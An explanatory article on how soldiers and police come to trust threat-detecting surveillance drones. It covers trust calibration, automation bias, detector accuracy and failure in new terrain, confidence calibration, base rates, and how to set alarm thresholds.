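# Human trust in military drones that detect threats

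## From the drone's camera to a person's decision

A threat-detecting surveillance drone is an uncrewed aircraft with a camera or other sensor and software that searches the pictures for people, vehicles, weapons or mines. When the software detects one of these, it alerts a person, who decides what to do. Soldiers and police officers who receive these alerts must judge how far to rely on a machine that is often right and sometimes wrong, usually about a place they cannot see. Psychologists and engineers call this judgement trust in automation. Much of their research comes from cockpits, ships' bridges and factory control rooms, and only part from drones.

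The software relieves people of a tiring job. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes how American soldiers without it watched the drone's video by eye, for long periods and over large areas of ground. The C5ISR Center, a US Army research centre, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA have worked on such software for small drones since 2019. In an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, one of their drones took off, flew to the area of interest, searched it and passed back the targets it had detected without further human action. Lafontaine writes for the centre's public affairs office and gives no figures for right and wrong detections. In August 2025 the Army had not yet issued the system to its units.

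Reconnaissance drones are spreading well beyond specialists. The U.S. Army's *New Army recon drone earns Soldier praise at first fielding* describes a supply brigade learning to use one, and its *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off*, about a June 2026 competition, mentions a strategy of equipping every level of the force. If detection software spreads with the drones, many of the people who rely on it will have had little training in what it can and cannot recognise.

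### Flight, perception and force

A drone called autonomous may do little on its own except fly. In a year-long study of weapon systems, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that autonomy supports several distinct capabilities, including mobility, targeting and intelligence. For a surveillance drone, it helps to distinguish autonomy in flight, in perception and in the use of force.

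Autonomy in flight means the aircraft takes off, chooses its route or follows a moving vehicle without a pilot, while autonomy in perception means software finds and labels objects in the picture. A drone can have only one of these, as when a soldier flies it by hand while its software marks vehicles, or when it flies itself and sends back plain video for a person to watch. In *人工智能赋能无人侦察机发展*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, 张 and 陈 (2026) write that reconnaissance drones with artificial intelligence have both, and can plan routes, classify targets and grade threats without live control from the ground. The article doesn't attribute these abilities to a particular aircraft or report any tests of them.

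A weapon uses force autonomously when it chooses a target and attacks it itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, explains how the US military classifies weapons by their autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can carry out the whole attack itself while an operator watches and can step in. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention. A drone's category depends on more than its engineering. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as one that an operator only supervises, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether each attack goes ahead.

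Unarmed drones fall outside this scheme. The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons excludes "unarmed platforms", however autonomous they are. A person may still decide to use force based on what an unarmed drone reports. According to SIPRI, international talks widened only in 2023 from autonomous weapons to other military uses of AI, such as targeting and intelligence analysis. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* compares the two kinds of system and examines how each affects the human role in decisions to use force.

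### One mission

Suppose a squad has to cross a village. The squad leader marks the area on a phone-sized device, like those American soldiers already carry for maps, and the drone takes off to search the streets ahead. When its software finds something of interest in the video, it produces a detection, which is a report that something is present at a certain place in the picture. It adds a classification, which is a label such as "armed person" or "truck", and a confidence score, which is a number that looks like a probability but may not be one.

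The system reports a threat when a detection scores above the alarm threshold, which somebody has set in advance. The squad leader then receives an alarm, perhaps as a symbol on the map with a picture attached. If no detection passes the threshold, the squad leader receives an all-clear, which can be an explicit message or an empty screen. When a system sends back only the targets it detects, an empty screen may mean that the street holds no threat, or that the drone skipped the street, lost its radio link, or viewed the street through smoke.

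The squad leader can now check the report, order the squad to take cover, advance, call for force (such as artillery or an armed drone) or do nothing. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader who tried the Army's system at Fort Irwin, liked being able to "choose which one to nominate and call for engagement". The soldier chooses from what the software has found, so anything it missed is not among the options.

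Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) used almost the same sequence in an experiment, described in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*. They showed 64 civilians and 65 military participants videos of a search through abandoned three-storey houses, filmed from the searcher's point of view, with a small drone flying ahead. On the first floor the drone reported danger and advised the searcher to proceed carefully, and there was an obstacle. On the second floor it reported that the way was clear and advised moving forward, but the searcher then encountered a thief in one house and a smoking home-made bomb in the other. The bomb turned out to be defective.

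Each participant saw two houses, and in one of them the drone's advice included a percentage for how certain it was. When it mistakenly gave the all-clear, it stated 70% certainty. Taken literally, this means that three in ten such all-clears would be wrong. That is a poor basis for deciding to walk round a corner, but the figure still sounds reassuring when a voice then advises the person to go on.

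Often nobody finds out whether the report was right. A squad that avoids a street because of an alarm does not learn whether there was a threat there, and a squad that crosses safely after an all-clear may have walked past a threat that stayed hidden.

### Who depends on the report, and what they can check

Soldiers on the ground have the most to lose when a drone wrongly reports that an area is clear, and they often have the fewest ways to check. They have their eyes and ears and perhaps a rifle sight, but units send drones ahead mainly to search areas they cannot see. At Fort Irwin, forward observers used the drone to search beyond their line of sight. Soldiers can send the drone back for another pass, but the same camera and software may repeat the mistake.

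An operator can compare the mark with the video itself, but operators lack spare attention, especially when they watch several feeds. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) describes a simulation in which each participant supervised four drones that photographed soldiers, and had to decide whether each picture showed a friend, an enemy or no target. In one condition, participants chose the label unaided. In another, they read the machine's suggestion before choosing. In a further condition, the label was already filled in, and they only had to confirm or change it. All of these conditions keep a human in the decision, but a hurried person can confirm a label while barely looking at the photograph.

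Alarms are also easier for an operator to check than misses, which are real threats that the system does not report. An alarm marks a place in the picture to look at, but the operator can catch a miss only by watching the whole feed, which is the work the software took over.

Analysts sit further from the danger and may have more time and more material to compare, such as recorded video they can replay, older pictures of the same place and intercepted radio signals. But they know only what somebody collected and sent them, and they cannot ask a villager what a man on a roof is doing.

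Commanders may see no video at all, only a symbol on a map or a subordinate's summary. Their best check is a second source. 张 and 陈 describe command networks that combine drone pictures, electronic signals and coordinates with data from satellites, ships, ground radar and aircraft. In principle, a commander can use such a network to check whether another sensor has detected the same object. But if the network copies one mistaken detection to several screens, commanders may mistake the copies for independent confirmations.

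Police officers can more often go and look, and can speak to the person the software has marked. But they may arrive with the label "armed person" already in mind and have only a second or two to see that the object is a phone. The people under the camera also depend on the report, but they never receive it and cannot correct it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on the machine when a mistake by the machine could cause harm. A soldier who is ready to enter a house because the drone has reported it clear trusts the drone, even if an order to wait keeps the soldier outside. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work relies on heavily, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. "Willingness" is closer to intention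 than Lee and See would like, but both definitions treat trust as a state of mind, separate from what the person does.

Reliance means acting on the drone's report, whatever the soldier feels about the drone. Soldiers rely on it when they walk into an area because the screen shows no threat, or take cover because of an alarm.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is in the current conditions. A drone may find trucks well on open ground by day but badly under trees at dusk. A patrol leader has calibrated trust if he relies on it in the first case and sends scouts in the second. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's abilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". They also say trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when the machine's reliability changes a great deal, as when a leader trusts the drone about equally in sunshine and in fog.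 Trust has what they call functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions, so an operator may trust the software to find people but doubt that it can tell a rifle from a spade.

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A drone operator makes a commission error by confirming the label "armed person" on a picture that plainly shows a farmer with a spade, and an omission error by overlooking a vehicle in full view because the software drew no box around it. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automatic navigation failed and the crew did not intervene. The word "bias" fits best when the person could have got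 better information. A soldier who steps on a mine after a false all-clear, with no other way of knowing it was there, has made no error of judgement that training could correct.

Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right, or more reliable than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used the term for people who prefer a human forecaster to a statistical model that forecasts better. In their example, a driver who leaves the usual route to work on a hunch and arrives late thinks little of it, but may be reluctant to use satellite navigation again if it makes the same mistake. A military example would be a platoon that stops using its drone after one false alarm and goes back to scouts who miss more threats. The experiments involved forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and put nobody in danger, so the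 findings may not apply to patrols even if the term does. Refusing to use a drone that is worse than the scouts is good calibration rather than algorithm aversion.

### Why the two come apart

Lee and See describe a chain from belief to action. What people believe about the machine shapes their attitude to it, their attitude shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. In Lee and See's example, operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

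Once a drone is in the air, the same pressure tends to have the opposite effect. A soldier who thinks the drone is unreliable might be crossing open ground when it warns him of a gunman behind a wall ahead. Looking for himself would mean standing still for half a minute, so he drops into a ditch. He has relied on the drone without trusting it, which is sensible because a needless dive would do him little harm. At the other end of the chain, there can also be little time for a second look. 张 and 陈, citing foreign press reports, say that a Russian drone found Ukrainian aircraft on an airfield in June 2026 and that the aircraft were destroyed tens of seconds later.

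Workload has a similar effect. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites earlier research in which people with heavy workloads used automation even when they had little trust in it. In Skitka's first study, students underestimated how reliable an automatic aid was but still followed most of its wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges beside it were always accurate.

Conversely, a soldier who fully trusts the drone may still have to wait for a second source before calling for artillery, because the unit's rules require it.

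Kox and colleagues measured trust by asking participants to rate their agreement with eight statements, such as "The drone provides good advice". The figure in the video walked on regardless of their answers, so the experiment provides evidence about trust but doesn't show what the same people would have done in the house. Conversely, an officer who sees a platoon obey every alarm cannot conclude that the soldiers believe the alarms.

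### Two kinds of harm

The U.S. Army's *Army accelerates fielding of advanced SUAS, enhancing combat capabilities* credits small drones with protecting troops by "detecting threats and identifying safe routes". A drone can get either task wrong. Acting on a false alarm, a reported threat where there is none, can kill someone who was no danger to anyone, and believing a false all-clear can kill the person who believed it. Disregarding a correct report is also harmful.

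| The drone's report | What is really there | If the person acts on the report | If the person disregards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A threat | The squad takes cover or responds in time | The squad walks into a danger it had warning of |
| Alarm | No threat | Lost time at best; at worst, an attack on a harmless person | No harm from the report |
| All-clear | No threat | The squad moves on quickly | The squad spends time, in the open, searching an empty street |
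| All-clear | A threat | The squad walks into the danger | The squad may find the threat before it does harm |

The harm from a false alarm depends on how soldiers respond to it. They lose a few minutes if they take cover, but if they call for artillery, the harm falls on whoever is at the target location, who had no say in how far to trust the drone. A false all-clear mostly harms the soldiers who relied on it, or the comrades who follow them. Soldiers who fear an ambush therefore have reason to want a low alarm threshold, which gives fewer misses and more false alarms. A farmer in the same field has reason to want a high threshold if an alarm can lead to shelling.

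## How the drone recognises a threat, and why it errs

The drone's software computes scores from a picture and compares them with an alarm threshold. It computes the scores in several steps, and an error can occur at each one.

### From the camera to the alarm

The software works only from the numbers in the camera's image, which is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers in a colour camera, for red, green and blue light, and one in a thermal camera, for heat. A warm body therefore shows up in a thermal image even in the dark, as long as the ground around it is cooler.

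A detector then searches the grid. Most detectors are neural networks, programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. To train one, people draw boxes around the objects in thousands of pictures and name each object. A training program then adjusts the numbers until the network's boxes and names are close to theirs. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 labelled pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book about the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The usual choice for small onboard computers is a family of detectors called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes YOLO as a single network that predicts boxes and labels from the full picture, which makes it fast enough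 for live video.

For each object it finds, the detector outputs a box, a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. It may draw several boxes around the same truck. Many systems therefore keep the highest-scoring box and delete those that overlap it. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the operator's screen will not show a detection that scores 0.49, even if it is a gunman.

Tracking links the detections in one video frame to those in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told Hendrix (2026) that the first algorithms the project sent to Somalia worked without tracking and judged every frame separately. They could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the box around it flickered on and off. The software also marked far too much, and the analysts quickly stopped using it. Marking a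 person with a solid blob instead of an open box could also hide a weapon on their shoulder.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested detectors for search-and-rescue drones and found that a short memory of earlier frames cut false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame, though it didn't clearly help the software find more people. Trackers lose an object when frames arrive too far apart or when trees hide it. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) tests trackers under these conditions on drone videos from Telegram, X and YouTube, chosen to resemble real combat. A box that stays steadily on an object can still have the wrong label, since a tracker following a rock labelled "person" will keep that label on it.

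### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. Precision is the share of its detections that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds:

Precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false alarms)

Recall = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + misses)

Suppose a set of drone pictures contains 100 armed people. The invented figures below show what one detector might report at three thresholds.

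| Alarm threshold | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 89% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65 | 35 | 35 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 85 | 215 | 15 | 28% | 85% |

The software is the same in every row. A squad leader who fears an ambush and picks 0.2 will get 300 alarms, of which 215 are wrong. One who picks 0.8 can believe most alarms but will get no alarm for 60 of the 100 gunmen. Precision also depends on the base rate, so the same detector will be less precise over a valley with hardly any gunmen.

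Real detectors behave the same way. Venkat and Anjali ran a standard small YOLO model on photographs from mountain search exercises at 15 locations that were not in its training data. At one threshold, it found 45.1% of the people and raised 0.87 false alarms per picture. Lowering the threshold increased these figures to 53.1% and 1.68. The 1,582 pictures contained 3,091 people, so precision, the share of detections that were correct, fell from about 50% to about 38%.

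A better model can avoid this trade-off. In the same study, the drone's computer picked the 16 most promising spots in each picture, and a larger model on the ground scored them again. Recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, and false alarms did not clearly change. Sending cut-outs of these spots took about 154 kilobytes per picture, far less than the full picture but still a load on a radio link that several drones may share.

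Researchers often summarise the trade-off between precision and recall with one figure, average precision, which averages precision over the range of recall. They count a box as correct if it overlaps the human-drawn box enough. A common version requires the area the two boxes share to be at least half of the area they cover together, and a stricter version averages the results over rising thresholds, up to 95%. An average precision of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the alarms are right, and it doesn't directly measure a squad's risk.

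### How big a rifle is in the picture

Simple geometry limits what the detector has to work with. When a camera points straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

ground distance per pixel = altitude × pixel pitch ÷ focal length

where pixel pitch is the width of one pixel on the camera's sensor. Take a camera with 2.4-micrometre pixels and an 8.8 mm lens. At 120 m, each pixel covers 120 × 0.0000024 ÷ 0.0088 metres, or about 3.3 cm. A person half a metre wide covers about 15 pixels, and a rifle 5 cm thick covers fewer than two. The rifle is a thin line, and so is the handle of a spade.

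At 400 m each pixel covers about 11 cm. The person is between four and five pixels wide and the rifle less than half a pixel, so the rifle's colour blends into that of the sleeve or the ground next to it. If a drone with this camera reports an "armed person" from 400 m, the label must come from something that appeared with weapons in the training pictures, such as the kind of place or the people nearby, because it can hardly come from the weapon's shape.

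A longer lens shows the rifle in more detail. With a focal length of 88 mm, the rifle covers about 15 pixels at 120 m, but the picture shows only a hundredth as much ground, so the drone needs far longer to search a village.

Software can also discard detail that the camera recorded. Liezenga and colleagues used the common input size of 640 by 640 pixels. A 4K video frame is 3,840 pixels wide, so shrinking it to 640 reduces a 15-pixel person to two or three pixels. The alternative is to cut the frame into tiles and search each at full resolution. Venkat and Anjali's 4K video required 24 tiles, and therefore 24 times the computing, on a machine powered by the flight battery.

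The objects a drone must recognise are often small in the picture. Many developers train their software on VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures from Chinese cities and suburbs. *HDMamba-YOLO* (2026) reports that 26% of the objects in VisDrone's training pictures are less than 16 pixels across and 60% are less than 32. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a person in a thermal picture taken from 60 to 130 m covers a few tens of pixels in total, or fewer.

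### Accuracy on people and vehicles

Published scores on VisDrone remain modest. *EFSI-DETR* (2026) lists detectors designed for drone pictures with an average precision of around 50% by the lenient measure and 30% by the strict one. Sarmah and Ranjan (2026) trained a very small YOLO model on VisDrone and measured a precision of 57.4% and a recall of 41% (*End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*). In their own flights, the model detected people almost without fail, but only from heights of 16 to 25 m, where a military drone would be easy to hear and shoot at.

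Vehicles are bigger, and how accurately a model detects them depends heavily on their type. In *UAVD-Mamba* (2025), a standard YOLO model working on colour images reached an average precision of 96.4% for cars and 95.0% for buses, but 74.4% for trucks, 56.3% for vans and 54.2% for freight cars. Types that look alike from above are probably easy to confuse, and the difference between a van and a truck may be the one that matters most to a soldier. The network also has fewer examples of the rarer types to learn from.

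Public pictures of military objects are scarce, so the few tests on them are valuable. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, used 1,700 drone pictures of soldiers, tanks, artillery and similar targets. Precision ranged from 62% to 75% and recall from 56% to 67%. Both were lowest when the researchers added light fog and blur, but average precision, a separate measure, was among the better results for those pictures. The ranking of conditions is therefore uncertain. The "thermal" and "night vision" pictures were recoloured versions of the originals, so they provide little evidence about real thermal cameras.

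Liezenga and colleagues ran a harder test with footage they filmed of soldiers' surroundings at military sites in France and Norway. It included battle tanks and other armoured vehicles, with snow, rain and trees obstructing the view. They kept the footage private, so no detector could have trained on it. They tested eight types of detector, which only had to tell people from vehicles. The best came close to an average precision of 30%, and all of them did poorly on small objects seen from the air. Extra training on VisDrone improved the results from the air but worsened them from the ground. An army that trains detectors on its own pictures should do better, and the researchers conclude that such training is still crucial.

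### When the place of use differs from the training pictures

A detector's published score can be too high if its test pictures resemble its training pictures too closely. In one release of the mountain-search collection, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test pictures were exact copies of training pictures. In an exploratory comparison on a thermal collection, their own small detector found 32.7% of people under the published split between training and test pictures, but 12.3% when no recording supplied pictures to both sets.

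Thresholds set at one location also work poorly at others. Venkat and Anjali chose thresholds at one location to produce a fixed rate of false alarms, then ran the software on pictures from other locations. The YOLO model overshot the target rate by 1.7 to 3.4 times. A unit that tunes its drone over its home training area should expect a similar excess of false alarms elsewhere.

Detection went worse in a real search than in any of these tests. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy applied a detector to 18,759 video frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. On standard test pictures, the detector had a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 84.0%. On the search video, it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

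Several things change between the test pictures and the field:

- **Altitude.** *TDBench* (2025) placed simulated cameras at heights from 5 to 150 m above identical scenes, and accuracy generally fell as height increased. In a field test of a search drone, *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) found the same trend for people: recall declined as each pixel covered more ground.
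- **Stillness and colour.** Venkat and Anjali filmed a person from several heights. At 117 m, the best version of the YOLO software had a walker among its 16 strongest detections in up to 92% of frames. For a person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes, the detectors managed between 0 and 7.5%. Someone lying in wait resembles the second person far more than the first.
- **Occlusion.** Leaves hide a person from an ordinary camera, however good the software is. One remedy combines thermal pictures from many points along a flight path, so that the leaves blur and the warm body remains. Venkat and Anjali report that a drone using it found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert. It flew at about 35 m and only 1 m per second, over people who stayed still.
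- **Weather.** *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews research on road pictures in which detectors met conditions unlike those of their training. At the chosen threshold they erred mainly by missing objects. If drones behave alike, soldiers would notice no change on the screen except that it had become quieter.

An enemy can make these problems worse by deliberately deceiving the software. Error rates measured on pictures without such deception are then too low, and published tests give little idea by how much.

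### Project Maven in three landscapes

Project Maven has the longest public record of detection software in war, although most of it comes from officials and from Manson's interviews, with few details of how anyone measured accuracy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in December 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, notes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* adds that algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses and that the software in Afghanistan mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

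The software improved, but it became less accurate when the landscape changed. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, the software had to process images of snow and Russian tanks. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30% and recovered only after the Americans had gathered new satellite pictures and their suppliers had retrained the algorithms. A unit in the opening days of a war may not have time for such retraining.

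In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's rate was closer to 60%, and it fell to 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures repeated by York (2024) in *NYT*. These are single percentages for one kind of object, and they don't include false alarms. Manson told The Wire China that the project's staff struggled to compare algorithms with people at all, because they had no baseline for human performance and the software could search areas that no human team could cover.

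A detector that does worse than people per picture can still find what they overlook. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. Both are single cases that the project's own staff had reason to remember. Long after the software reached Ukraine, it still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre it assessed.

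Most of this concerns software that runs on large computers far from the front. Running it on the drone itself is harder. Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the Pentagon was developing.

Armies are now collecting far more pictures. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Ukraine gave allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone video. TechRadar's *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* describes an American company that has added 500,000 hours to its training library. Someone still has to label the video. The military volunteers who first labelled Maven's pictures were inconsistent, and some wrote expletives on them. Video from Ukrainian fields should also help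 most in places that look similar.

### Why a wrong label can have a high score

Detectors err in new places, and their confidence scores often stay high there. If the scores fell too, the errors would matter less, because a squad leader could ignore the low-scoring detections.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, while its scores implied that it was right 90% of the time. Simpson blamed the training data. The article doesn't give the number of pictures, and a single test of an experimental program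 can't show how large the gap usually is.

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, describes detections that score 0.8 and are correct about 80% of the time. When the setting changes, scores often become too high or too low, by amounts that vary with the kind and size of object. Scores can also be poorly calibrated when the setting hasn't changed. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network that judged whether pictures contained a vehicle gave scores that were too close to 0 or 1.

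The score reflects how strongly a new picture fits the patterns the network learned in training, which separated tanks from everything else in those particular pictures. If a boulder in another country has the outline and shadow of a tank, it fits those patterns and scores like a tank. To score it low, the network would have needed training pictures of such boulders without a box around them. An ordinary score also doesn't measure how unfamiliar the whole scene is, and a network trained only on the labels "person" and "vehicle" has no label for a new kind of object.

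Engineers can recalibrate a detector's confidence scores by comparing them with the correct answers on a set of labelled pictures and rescaling them. The usual methods assume that those pictures resemble the place of use, which is not true in a new country. *Correctness Metric Matters* cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that, for tiny people in thermal drone pictures, the fault arises in training and later rescaling cannot correct it. Recalibration also does not improve the detection itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a study in which recalibration made the scores on foggy road pictures more reliable, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

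Another problem is that an all-clear usually has no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that an object detector scores the boxes it draws but gives no probability that the rest of the picture is empty. An ordinary detector therefore could not supply a figure like the 70% in Kox and colleagues' experiment, and designers who want to display one have to build and test something extra to produce it.

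### Seeing a rifle and knowing what it is for

Even when the detector correctly identifies a man holding a rifle, the image may not show whether he is a threat. He may be an enemy fighter, a soldier from the squad's own side, a policeman or a herdsman guarding his animals, and the pixels could be identical in all four cases. Similarly, two people digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and a sharper image would show the spade more clearly without showing why they are digging.

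Detectors' labels reflect this limit. Shuvo and colleagues' software can report a "soldier" but has no label for which side the soldier is on. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, vans and family cars into one class, "vehicle". *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from NGA, the US mapping and imagery agency that runs part of Maven, describes software that identifies and characterises "features and objects". Software can miss even visible signs of whether an object is dangerous. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off.

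Some systems report a "threat" or rank threats by urgency. For a system to do this, someone must first write a rule, such as one that counts an armed person within 200 m of a patrol as hostile, or train the software on scenes that people have marked as hostile. Under the 200 m rule, an armed herdsman who walks towards the patrol to ask what it wants would count as hostile.

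## What an alarm or an all-clear is worth

A soldier who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the person in the picture is a threat. That depends on both the detector's accuracy and what share of the people the drone scanned were threats. The calculations below count everyone who carries a weapon as a threat, so they leave out cases like the armed herdsman.

### One detector in two places

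The software is correct when it raises an alarm for an armed person, called a hit, or raises no alarm for an unarmed person, called a correct rejection. Its two possible errors are misses and false alarms.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of armed people (its hit rate, or recall) and 5% of unarmed people (its false-alarm rate). It scans 1,000 people in a quiet market town, where 10 are armed, and 1,000 people in a militia-occupied village, where 300 are armed.

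| | Town, 10 armed | Village, 300 armed |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 270 |
| Misses | 1 | 30 |
| False alarms | 49.5 | 35 |
| Correct rejections | 940.5 | 665 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15% | 89% |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 0.1% | 4% |

(The halves are averages over many such scans.)

The detector is the same in both columns. In the town, a soldier who gets an alarm is probably looking at an unarmed person, because 5% of the 990 unarmed people is about 50 false alarms, while 90% of the 10 armed people is only 9 correct ones. In the village he is probably looking at a gunman, but an all-clear is less reliable there. If a squad walks past 20 people the drone has cleared, the chance that at least one of them is armed is about 2% in the town and 59% in the village, assuming the gunmen are scattered at random.

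Overall accuracy, the share of people the detector judges correctly, does not show this difference. It is about 95% in the town and 94% in the village. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would judge 99% of the people in the town correctly.

### Bayes' rule

The table is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a threat after a report. If p is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

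Probability of a threat after an alarm = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Probability of a threat after an all-clear = p × (1 − h) ÷ (p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

The rule is easier to use with odds. In the town, the odds that a person is armed are 1 to 99 before the drone reports anything. An alarm multiplies them by h ÷ f, which is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so they become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. An all-clear multiplies the starting odds by (1 − h) ÷ (1 − f), or about 0.105. The starting odds depend on the place, and the detector determines how much a report changes them.

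An alarm that is usually false can therefore still be informative. In the town, it raises the chance of a weapon from 1% to 15%, which is reason enough to look again or step behind a wall. A squad that ignores such alarms because most are false loses useful information.

The problem affects every kind of warning about rare dangers. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that few warnings are true even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict, and that operators often respond slowly or not at all as a result. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same calculation for cars, where collisions are so rare that most alarms from a good system would be false. *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation* (Baur and Nitsche, 2025) gives the example of a round object that looks like a landmine. It is much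 more likely to be a mine in an area already known to be dangerous than in a busy American grocery store, where it is almost certainly something else.

In the field, a soldier has to estimate the base rate from intelligence reports, the time of day and recent events in the area. If 5% of the people in the town are armed instead of 1%, the chance that an alarm is true rises from 15% to 49%. The hit and false-alarm rates are uncertain too, since both can change with the landscape.

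### Where to set the threshold

Signal detection theory, which radar engineers developed and psychologists adopted to study perception, gives a way to choose the alarm threshold. It starts from the fact that armed people tend to get higher scores than unarmed people, but the two ranges overlap. Because of this overlap, a lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms.

The theory separates the choice of threshold from the quality of the detector. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves' centres, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the detector tells the groups apart:

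d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For the detector above, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. Flying lower or training the software on better pictures can increase d′, but changing the threshold can't.

The best threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let P be the probability that a person is a threat, given the score. If the system raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, the expected cost is P × the cost of a miss. Each cost is the extra harm compared with the right response in the same situation. The system should raise an alarm when silence would cost more, which means when

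P ÷ (1 − P) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

By Bayes' rule, P ÷ (1 − P) equals the starting odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among armed people than among unarmed people. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule for an alarm:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The first factor makes the system require stronger evidence where threats are rare. The second does the same where a false alarm is more harmful, as when soldiers respond by firing instead of taking cover.

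In the first hypothetical case, the squad only takes cover, and failing to do so when there is a gunman is 100 times as bad as taking cover needlessly. In the second, the squad fires, and shooting a harmless person is 10 times as bad as leaving a gunman alone. Both ratios are invented, and the last two columns assume the bell curves described above.

| Response to an alarm | Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Armed people reported | Unarmed people reported |
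|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking cover | 1% | 0.99 | 93% | 7% |
| Taking cover | 30% | 0.023 | 99.7% | 43% |
| Firing | 1% | 990 | 19% | 0.007% |
| Firing | 30% | 23 | 65% | 0.6% |

The best threshold for deciding when to take cover in the village produces alarms for 43% of the harmless people. The best threshold for deciding when to fire in the town produces no alarm for four in five gunmen. No single threshold comes close to serving both purposes, yet whoever sets it often doesn't know what the person who hears the alarm will do. One solution is to use a low threshold to prompt a closer look, which takes a few seconds, and to require much stronger evidence before anyone fires. Whether soldiers may fire also depends on the law, not only on the cost ratio.

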